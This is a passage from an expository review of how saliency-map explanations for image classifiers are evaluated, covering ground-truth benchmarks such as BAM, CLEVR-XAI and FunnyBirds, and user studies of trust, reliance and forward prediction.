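The maps were also little help in telling the networks apart. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the test, highlighted nearly every object under every rule. In slides for a conference talk, Kim and colleagues show maps from four models and ask whether any relies on the letter alone; two of them do. The general pattern held for two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, every method's PAFL in its worst bucket was far below 0.5, even for the single-object rules.

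### Bird photographs with random labels

Unlike SMERF images, which contain only the planted objects, photographs contain much else that a network could learn from. Zhou and colleagues made this other content useless for predicting the label. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species from Flickr and trained networks on pairs of easily confused species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. Each photograph kept its label with probability $r$ and otherwise received the label of the other species. A network that uses only the bird therefore has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. In the main experiment $r$ was 0.5, so the bird carried no information about the label.

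The researchers then altered every photograph that had one of the two new labels and left the others as they were. They used five alterations: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, and a stripe with random pixels. A network can beat 50% only by using the alteration. With 200 test photographs, the probability that a guessing network gets at least 190 right is

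$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{200} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44}.$$

High accuracy therefore does the work of the verification step, and nobody has to show the network strange images.

The watermark appeared at a random position within a fixed rectangle, and a network may recognise the unmarked class because that rectangle is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore treated the whole region where the alteration could appear as the correct answer. They scored each map by the share of its absolute values inside that region.

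Of the 100 trained networks, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the share of attribution on the relevant regions should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came near that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% on regions that covered 40% of the image, where a uniform map would have scored 40%.

The maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts one class when it detects the watermark and defaults to the other when it doesn't. LIME can hide a watermark and record the change in the output, but hiding an empty patch of sky doesn't make a watermark appear, so LIME assigns that patch no importance. The same problem could arise when a doctor asks why a model classified a scan as healthy, since the reason may be that something is absent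 from the scan.

Other results bear on whether maps can uncover artifacts that nobody suspects. As a network's accuracy rises during training, its use of the alteration must rise too, but only SHAP with watermarks consistently showed this increase. SHAP also gave more weight to watermarks in larger type, although an auditor needs more help finding small watermarks than large ones.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird is informative again and a network may use both the bird and the alteration. Shapley values then set a minimum for the altered region. Let $a(O)$ be the accuracy that the network could reach from the rest of the image alone. For a perfect network, the altered region's share of the Shapley values is

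$$1.5 - a(O) \;\ge\; 1.5 - r.$$

With $r = 0.8$, at least 70% of the attribution should fall on the altered region. Many maps were inconsistent with this minimum.

The right answer is less certain for some alterations than Zhou and colleagues suggest. High accuracy proves that the network needs the altered region, but it may also use other parts of the image. For example, comparing the centre of a photograph with the brightness of the rest helps to detect whether the centre has been darkened. The rest would then be a suppressor variable, like the wall behind the baseball, and a map that marked it could be faithful. A watermark is recognisable by itself, so the results for watermarks are the most reliable.

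### Other ways to fix the answer

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) makes only a relative claim about how important a feature is. Its collection, BAM, contains 100,000 images, each showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog, in front of one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bamboo forest. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. A good saliency map should give the dog more weight for the object network than for the scene network.

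Yang and Kim verified the difference by showing both networks the scenes without the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the clearest contrast between the networks. Guided backpropagation drew the dog's edges regardless of how much the dog mattered. Zhou and colleagues object that a pasted dog leaves its outline in the surrounding scene, so a network could recognise the dog from pixels outside it.

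Mosaics of photographs can test saliency maps without any new training. In the grid pointing game, researchers take four photographs of different classes, each classified by the network with high confidence, and arrange them in a 2 by 2 grid. They compute the map for one class and measure the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell, which would be 25% for a uniform map. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) uses similar mosaics. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the score to negative attribution, so a method also scores higher when it marks the other photographs as evidence against the class.

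Scoring a saliency map on a mosaic assumes that all the evidence for a class lies in that class's own photograph. But if the mosaic contains two breeds of dog, the network may find evidence for one breed in the picture of the other. A low score could therefore come from a fault in either the map or the model. *Focus!* searches for pairs of classes with low scores and treats them as signs of bias in the model.

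In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) removed this ambiguity by rebuilding the network to process each photograph separately, with a separate output for each cell. The other cells cannot influence a cell's score, so any attribution outside that cell is an error, whatever the network has learned. They put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners and computed the map for one corner's output. Grad-CAM marked both corners because it averages gradients over the whole feature map and so loses their location.

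Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly on this test, but they could hardly do otherwise, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. The test is therefore good at exposing errors, but a high score is weak evidence of a method's quality. The right answer is also unknown within the correct cell, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. On ordinary grids, they found that much of Grad-CAM's lead came from explaining only the last part of the network. Integrated Gradients did about as well when they applied it to the same layer.

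*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses questions to determine which object in an image is relevant. The images are computer renderings of three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. The question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" makes the sphere the relevant object, and another question about the same picture makes a different object relevant. The network answered 98.2% of such simple questions correctly. With each method's best settings, layer-wise relevance propagation placed an average of 85% of its attribution on the relevant object, compared with 71% for Integrated Gradients and 9% for Grad-CAM. With a black baseline, the figure for Integrated Gradients fell to 27%.

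To check that the network used the target object, Arras and colleagues looked at questions about colour instead of editing the images. A network can answer such questions only by using the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than two percentage points, which suggests that the network used the target object for the other questions too. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the maps under test.

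Grad-CAM was among the best methods on BAM and the worst on CLEVR-XAI. Object size probably explains part of the reversal. BAM's pasted objects were between a third and half the size of the scene, while many CLEVR-XAI objects are small enough for a coarse map to spill over their edges. On large objects, Grad-CAM's share rose from 9% to 29%, still far below layer-wise relevance propagation's 91%.

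*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures how much each body part matters to a network instead of assuming it. The researchers rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To test the beak, for example, they render the same bird without it and record the change in the class score. The network was trained on images that included birds with missing parts, so the test images resemble its training data. This avoids the main problem with deletion tests on photographs.

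Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. BagNet, which scores small patches separately, had the highest overall score. It resembles the patch network that Wienholt and colleagues built for chest X-rays. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. All the methods were weak at ranking parts by importance, even when they found the important ones.

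### Sixteen designs without an agreed winner

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed sixteen such designs in February 2026. Twelve use a yes-or-no mask as the answer key, so they cannot record that a beak matters twice as much as a tail. Eleven work only with their own images. The other five can be applied to new data, but all of them build composite images, mostly mosaics of real photographs, so a hospital that wants to use its own scans has little choice of design.

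The studies also name different methods as best, although they were meant to settle such disagreements. Some methods never come first, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see as a kind of negative consensus, and they suspect that these methods are unreliable. For many methods this is weak evidence, since 13 of the 32 in the review appeared in only one study. The disagreement over the best method is less surprising than it sounds, because a method can do well on one test and badly on another. BAM rewards a contrast between two networks, Rao and colleagues' test penalises attribution in impossible places, and CLEVR-XAI requires precision on small objects.

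### How much a failure on easy images proves

Letters, boxes and cartoon birds are unlike anything that people need explained, but Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Kim and colleagues make the same argument for SMERF, and their tests with stadium backgrounds support it, since scores got worse as the images became more realistic. Hesse and colleagues found that realistic backgrounds and textures made little difference, because the networks learned to ignore them. Neither result suggests that methods do better on real photographs than on artificial images.

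Still, the argument holds only if the cause of the failure is also present in real use. Grad-CAM averages its gradients wherever it is applied, so it may mark two bats in a news photograph when the network used only one. Its coarse maps are a serious handicap when the object is a tiny sphere, but a much smaller one when it is a dog that fills half the picture. A failure is therefore most informative when researchers can explain it. Success on easy images is weaker evidence, because a real model may combine many features in ways that no benchmark covers.

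A harder objection to answer is that models may use a planted feature in ways its designers did not foresee. A network can respond to the absence of a watermark, to the outline around a pasted dog, or to the corners of a triangle, as might have happened with the Bologna team's pasted shapes. A faithful map would then lose points. FunnyBirds is the least vulnerable because it measures the effect of each part, but it removes only one part at a time, which undervalues parts that can replace each other, like the bat and the hitter in the two-cue example. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because most maps also score each feature separately.

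None of these designs provides the ground truth for a model in actual use. In FunnyBirds, too, the ranking of methods changed from one network to another. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check whether their chosen method finds it. A picture agency could randomly label its sports photographs "bat" or "racket", stamp a small logo on every "bat", and train a copy of its classifier on them. If the maps miss the logo, they could also miss a logo that the real classifier uses. If the maps find it, the method can reveal a mark of that size and contrast in that type of network, but the agency would need another dry run for a fainter mark.

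## Measuring whether a map changes trust

A picture agency can use a dry run to find out whether its maps pick up a stamped logo, but it needs an experiment with people to find out what the archivist will do when she sees them. Researchers describe many such experiments as studies of trust, but the experiments record different things: answers to a questionnaire, a choice between two models, how often people accept a model's output, or how well they tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. The same map can raise one of these measures and lower another.

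### Asking people whether they trust a model

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", in the expectation that the other will do something important. The archivist is vulnerable in this sense if she lets the classifier's labels into the catalogue unchecked and takes the blame for mistakes, whereas a crowd worker who is paid the same whatever he answers risks nothing. Jacovi and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

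Some definitions make trust an intention or a behaviour, according to *In AI We Trust?* (2019), but most researchers treat it as an attitude and use a questionnaire. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI do so. People rate how far they agree with statements such as these:

- "I am confident in the [tool]. I feel that it works well." (from *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025))
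- "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." (from the same questionnaire)
- "The system is deceptive." (from a widely used scale of 2000, which Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, reprint)
- "I would trust the saliency maps completely." (from Kares and colleagues, who also ask about the classifier in the same words)

It matters whether researchers ask users about trust in the map or in the model, because a map that exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut deserves trust even though the model does not.

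Researchers most often use the scale of 2000. It has seven positive statements and five negative ones, and many researchers reverse the negative ratings and average everything into one score. Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice on 1,485 people, who each watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle. One system behaved well and the other badly (the bad chatbot claimed that the sky was brown). Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score, though the two-score version still missed one of the usual criteria for a good fit.

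A single score can hide a real change. Suppose that maps raise a group's average on the seven trust statements from 4 to 4.5, because people can follow the model better, and on the five distrust statements from 3 to 3.7, because they also notice its oddities. On a seven-point scale, the reversed distrust ratings fall from 5 to 4.3. The combined score is

$$\frac{7 \times 4 + 5 \times 5}{12} = 4.42 \quad\text{before and}\quad \frac{7 \times 4.5 + 5 \times 4.3}{12} = 4.42 \quad\text{after,}$$

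so the study would report that the maps had no effect.

### Counting what people do

Watching behaviour avoids these problems of wording, but the simplest count is misleading. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and is right on 80 of 100 photographs. The archivist sees each label and accepts or overrules it. Because there are only two labels, overruling a wrong label always gives the correct one.

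| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| Agreement with the model (of 100) | 80 | 94 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 80 | 78 |

A study that measured trust by agreement would report a large rise, from 80 to 94. But her decisions got slightly worse, because the maps led her to accept six more right labels and eight more wrong ones. She would now make fewer mistakes if she accepted every label.

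In general, if the model is right with probability $p$, and people accept a share $\alpha$ of its right outputs and a share $\beta$ of its wrong ones, then on a two-way decision

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,\alpha + (1-p)(1-\beta).$$

In the example, the maps raise $\alpha$ from 0.875 to 0.95 and $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.9. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same changes would raise her accuracy from 83.75% to 86.5%, even though she would catch only a tenth of the model's mistakes instead of half. Final accuracy can therefore improve because people have become more compliant. A reader needs $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately to judge whether reliance is appropriate.

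Even these two figures do not show that the archivist followed the model, since she may have accepted a label that she would have chosen anyway. Most recent studies therefore ask people to decide once before they see the output and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It allows two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

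$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the archivist, working alone, gets 72 of the 100 photographs right. These include 60 of the 80 that the model gets right and 12 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Suppose also that she never abandons an answer that the model shares. When she sees the model's answers without maps, she corrects 10 of her 20 mistakes where the model is right (an RAIR of 0.50) and keeps 10 of her 12 correct answers where it is wrong (an RSR of 0.83). With maps, she corrects 16 of the 20 (0.80) but keeps only 2 of the 12 (0.17). The maps make her better at taking good advice but much worse at resisting bad advice.

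Such studies can define "overreliance" differently, and percentages based on different definitions are not comparable. An older definition counts every wrong output that a person finally accepts, so the archivist's overreliance rises from 50% to 90%. A newer one excludes the eight photographs on which the archivist had already made the model's mistake, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. By that definition, overreliance rises from 17% to 83%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) presents both definitions alongside a third scheme, which uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" for correcting a mistake after good advice.

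Asking people to commit to a first answer may also make them slower to change their minds, and it differs from work in a newsroom or a clinic, where the label, the map and the image often appear together. Four of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed the advice from the start, in some cases alongside a two-step experiment. That is closer to such working conditions, but researchers can't compute the ratios without a first answer.

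### What to compare the map with

The archivist gets 72 photographs right alone, 80 with the model's labels, and 78 with labels and maps. A study that compared only the first and last figures would find a gain of six, but that gain comes from the labels, and adding maps lowers the score by two. A group with no advice shows whether the whole system helps people. To measure the effect of the maps, a study needs a group that sees the same labels without them.

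Scores for the model alone are also worth reporting. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds another benchmark, the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own judgement with the model's output. The archivist and the model disagree on 32 photographs, and the model is right on 20 of them. Someone who knew only the two answers would therefore do best by always siding with the model, which gives 80 correct decisions. If the archivist could always tell which answer was right when they disagreed, she would make 92 correct decisions. A map is useful here only if it helps her recognise the 12 disagreements in which the model is wrong.

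Including a group that sees meaningless maps tests whether a map's content matters or just its presence. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, and that an empty reason worked nearly as well as a real one unless complying had serious consequences. A red patch might work the same way. If archivists who see randomly placed patches agree with the model 93 times, almost the whole rise from 80 to 94 comes from having a patch on the photograph. If they agree only 80 times, the rise comes from the patch's position.

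It is hard to make a map that looks real but is meaningless. Random speckles don't look like a Grad-CAM blob, so people may notice that something is wrong. A map taken from another photograph looks real, but it will sometimes highlight the object by chance, especially if most objects are near the centre.

Some studies compare only different kinds of map. Kares and colleagues gave separate groups Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation maps and found no difference in stated trust. Because every participant saw a map, the result doesn't show whether maps raise trust, lower it or have no effect on it.

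### The early studies

Researchers often cite three early studies when they write that saliency maps build trust. The best known is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

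The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

In this study the maps lowered trust, which was the right result for a classifier that detected snow. The jump from 12 to 25 is good evidence that maps can help trained people spot a blatant shortcut, but weaker evidence about trust. No group answered twice without seeing maps, so some students may have changed their minds just because they looked again and were asked again. The experiment also had no good classifier, so the figures would have looked the same if the maps had made the students suspicious of every model.

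The LIME paper also includes an early version of another measure, in which people choose between two models. Crowd workers compared two text classifiers that labeled documents as Christian or atheist. The classifier with the higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) did worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%) because it relied on quirks of the original collection. Most workers who saw explanations from both picked the one that did better on the new pages. This is a demanding test because the worse model had the higher test accuracy, but the task involved text, not images.

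When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they extended the test of choosing between models to saliency maps. They compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older network. On PASCAL VOC 2007, VGG-16 had a mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, of 79.09, and AlexNet had 69.20. The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so that raters could tell the models apart only by their maps. For each image, 54 crowd workers rated the relative reliability of the two models on a scale from −2 to 2, on which 1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

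The workers tended to favour the stronger network. But guided backpropagation produced most of this effect, and its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights. Workers may have preferred whichever maps looked tidier. With a single pair of networks, any visible difference in style would favour one of them, and half the time that would be the more accurate one by chance. Showing that people can judge a network's accuracy from its maps would require several pairs.

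Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) used a similar design to evaluate D-RISE in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. They chose 242 objects that both a strong detector (a mean average precision of 55.3%) and a weak one (33.1%) had found correctly, and collected five responses for each object from a pool of 32 crowd workers. Workers preferred the strong detector's map in 50.2% of the responses and the weak detector's in 27.4%. Among responses that expressed a preference, the split was about 65 to 35.

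This result appears in the paper's section on user trust, but the workers judged which explanation was better. They did not rate the detectors or decide whether to use them. The result shows that maps from the stronger detector looked better to people, which is a finding about plausibility.

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, repeated the comparison with their own attribution method and two detectors that were closer in quality, at 42.3% and 36.6%. The better detector's maps won by 38.2% to 28.6%, or about 57 to 43 without the ties. A smaller margin would be expected if maps reflect a detector's quality, but the two studies also used different methods, detectors and objects. Zhao and Chan also asked 40 people to rank maps from four attribution methods by how reasonable they looked, and reported the winner's lead as "significantly higher human trust". All four maps explained the same detector,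 so the ranking doesn't measure how much anyone trusted it.

In all three comparisons between image models, people saw only cases that the models got right, so the archivist's main difficulty, a wrong label with a persuasive map, could not arise.

### When stated trust and behaviour come apart

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, used a text classification task to measure attitude and behaviour in the same people. Participants first marked 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's answers shown. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Each tweet had no highlighting, the four words that most influenced the classifier's answer highlighted, or four random words highlighted.

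To check that the faithful highlights marked the words the classifiers relied on, the researchers reduced each tweet to its four highlighted words. The classifiers gave the same answer as before at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for random words. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid responses, and each saw only one of the nine combinations. The table shows their average score on a 19-item trust questionnaire, and how often they switched to the classifier's answer when they were right and it was wrong.

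| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

Stated trust mostly rose and fell with the classifier's accuracy, and highlighting never increased trust. With the best classifier, people reported the most trust when they saw no highlights, yet those who saw faithful highlights were six times as likely to make a mistake by following the classifier. They also corrected their own mistakes slightly more often (32% of cases, compared with 26%). Judging by the questionnaire alone, highlighting would have seemed to make people more cautious.

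Another weakness of the questionnaire was that people seem to have rated a classifier's predictability by how often it was right. The worst classifier always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so the two were equally predictable. But without highlights, people rated the best one 3.2 for predictability and the worst one 2.1.

The behavioural figures rest on few observations. The best classifier made so few mistakes that each participant had at most one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With about 32 people in each group, 36% and 6% are roughly eleven people and two. Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call this measure ambiguous and highly variable, and say it needs validation.

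It is also uncertain how far the result applies to images. A reader can see at once whether four highlighted words are offensive, but a red patch on a photograph does not show what in the patch mattered. The gap may well differ in size for saliency maps, but an image study would need to record both measures to detect any gap.

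## What experiments with general users found

In forward prediction experiments, people study some of a model's past outputs, with or without saliency maps, and then predict its output on new images. Someone who understands the model should be able to do this. In other experiments, people use the model's labels to make their own decisions, or rate how much they trust the model. Saliency maps have helped with some of these tasks and not with others, and the results often depend on the images.

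### Predicting the model's output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, the participants studied 12 similar examples. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and wrongly detected it in the other three. Half the participants also saw a saliency map, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, next to each example. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about, so the maps could not reveal the answer. Each correct prediction earned a bonus of 50 pence.

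People who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who did not (p = 0.045). On 14 photographs, that is 8.5 correct predictions instead of 7.7. The maps did not change how confident people were.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they correctly predicted the network's answer for 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, but for only 46.9% of those with a false alarm and 36.7% of those with a miss. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, although it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs. Always answering "it will find the animal" would have scored 10 out of 14, or 71%, better than the average with maps. Participants could not have known this, but it shows how little they had learned about the network.

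The maps changed what people paid attention to. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. Parts of the animal and its equipment, such as legs, outline or saddle, made up 83.9% of the features mentioned by people with maps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people without them. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colours. The researchers suspect that maps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the network but have no particular location in the image. They also point out that the map of a missed animal is nearly blank, so it doesn't show what the network failed to find.

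*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger test of forward prediction, with 1,150 crowd workers. After screening, about 240 people remained for each of three image collections. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. Six groups studied maps from different attribution methods, and one group had no maps. Another group saw saliency maps in the older sense, which mark whatever stands out to the eye and do not depend on the network.

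The first collection recreated the wolves and huskies from the LIME paper and used a network that relied on the background. The second contained leaves from two plant families that laypeople can hardly tell apart. The third contained kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confused. For the wolves and the foxes, half of the network's answers were wrong, so people could not do well just by recognising the animal. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for some of the groups.

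| Maps during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradients | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM raised the score by 21 points on the wolves and huskies but had the lowest score of all on the foxes, where no method gave a significant improvement. Plain gradients helped little with the wolves and huskies but were among the best methods for the leaves.

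Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. A red patch on the snow is enough to suggest that the network uses snow. A red patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the network responds to the ear's width, its tip or its colour. To test this, the researchers compared the marked regions of the two classes using software that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the maps were, and the regions looked most alike for the foxes. This fits the explanation, but the foxes, unlike the other collections, were chosen because the network got so many wrong, and its mistakes may not have followed any rule that people could learn.

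People may be able to learn how a model behaves without saliency maps. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, tested 68 people on a detector that finds vehicles in driving scenes. During training, everyone saw the detector's hits, misses and false alarms marked with boxes of different colours, and some participants could also switch to saliency maps. Afterwards, people were better than before at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output, but no better at telling which vehicles the detector would miss. The maps made no significant difference to any of these results. Qi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit.

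Eye tracking suggested that the maps added little because people were already looking at the features that mattered to the detector. Maps would also add little for any other model that uses roughly the features a person would use, whereas people might not have thought of the snow behind the wolves.

### Deciding whether to accept a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 laypeople a photograph with a neural network's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. About half judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged dog breeds. Everyone also saw a short definition of the label and three typical photographs of that class.

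Some groups saw nothing more. Others saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small areas of the image that best preserve the class score. One group saw a heatmap from separate software that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class most similar to the photograph. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions.

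| Additional help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM or the unrelated heatmap, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar images than with no additional help. The small drop with Grad-CAM was not significant, so the experiment does not show that saliency maps in general make people worse at judging dog breeds.

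The classifier's label was right for only a third of the images behind these averages. In another third the classifier had made an ordinary mistake, and the last third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dog breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated what the scores on unaltered photographs would be if easy and hard cases were as common as in the full collections. They compared these scores with those of a rule that accepts a label, without human input, whenever the classifier's confidence is high enough. On ImageNet, the rule scored 80.8%, people shown only the classifier's confidence scored 84.8%, and people shown heatmaps scored up to 88.8%, the study's best result for heatmaps. But the heatmap that ignored the classifier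 gave a similar gain, so the benefit is very unlikely to have come from information about what the classifier used. The heatmaps may have helped by pointing out the main object or by making people more careful.

For unaltered dog photographs, the rule scored 81.1%. Only people who saw similar images did better, at 82.9%. Those who saw the confidence score alone or any of the heatmaps did worse. Most people can recognize everyday objects, but few can tell a Bernese mountain dog from a Gordon setter. The heatmaps often covered much of the dog's body without highlighting a feature that would identify the breed. On the adversarial dog images, people with any kind of visual help were more likely to accept the wrong label.

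The team repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. The groups are too small for a reliable estimate of the difference, but the results show no sign that expertise made the maps more useful.

Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) in which people guessed someone's age from a photograph of the face with a model's help. Adding Integrated Gradients maps did not significantly improve their guesses. Another test, HIVE (2022), hides the true label so that people cannot rely on what they already know. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes the task: people see an image with several explanations and have to pick the correct prediction. People with Grad-CAM maps did better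 than chance, according to Kares and colleagues, but HIVE's creators did not test whether one kind of saliency map was significantly better than another.

### Picking mushrooms with an app

The most encouraging results come from Linz, Austria, where computer scientists and psychologists asked people to imagine gathering mushrooms for a stew. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments with a fictitious phone app. The app used a real but deliberately imperfect network to list the most likely species for each photograph, with their probabilities and whether they were edible. All the mushrooms had lookalikes, and people had to say whether each one was edible and whether they would pick it.

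The first experiment had 410 online participants. Some saw only the app's predictions, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map and the most similar photograph of each predicted species. Participants who saw the explanations made significantly more correct decisions. A short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect.

The researchers then repeated the experiment at an arts festival in 2021, where visitors walked through an artificial forest and used tablets to scan model mushrooms. The 328 visitors with usable data again made more correct decisions when they had the explanations. Some of the first experiment's results on self-reported trust did not replicate.

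The researchers concluded that visual explanations can lead to "more adequate trust". People made better decisions with the explanations in two very different settings. But both experiments combined the saliency map with similar photographs, so neither shows that the map itself helped. At the festival, most visitors who had seen the explanations said they had looked mainly at the photographs, and many found Grad-CAM hard to understand.

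The third experiment assigned each of 501 people to one of four versions of the app, which showed no explanation, similar photographs, a Grad-CAM map, or new maps with verbal labels for what each one highlighted. Similar photographs helped most. Both these and the labelled maps worked particularly well when the explanation looked reassuring and the prediction was right, or when the explanation looked suspicious and the prediction was wrong.

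As in the ImageNet experiment, pictures of similar cases were more useful than marks on the image. One reason may be that people can compare a photograph of a death cap with the mushroom in front of them, as they would with a field guide, even if they learn nothing about the network.

### Rating the model

Kares and colleagues combined questions about trust with a test of what people had learned about a network. The 166 participants were mostly graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network would label correctly. They then judged which of six further images it would label correctly.

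| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Stated trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |

People shown Grad-CAM maps estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than those shown LIME or guided backpropagation maps. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group, but not significantly fewer than the guided backpropagation group. Although the Grad-CAM group had learned more about the network, trust and satisfaction with the explanations were almost identical across the three groups. The study had no comparison group without maps.

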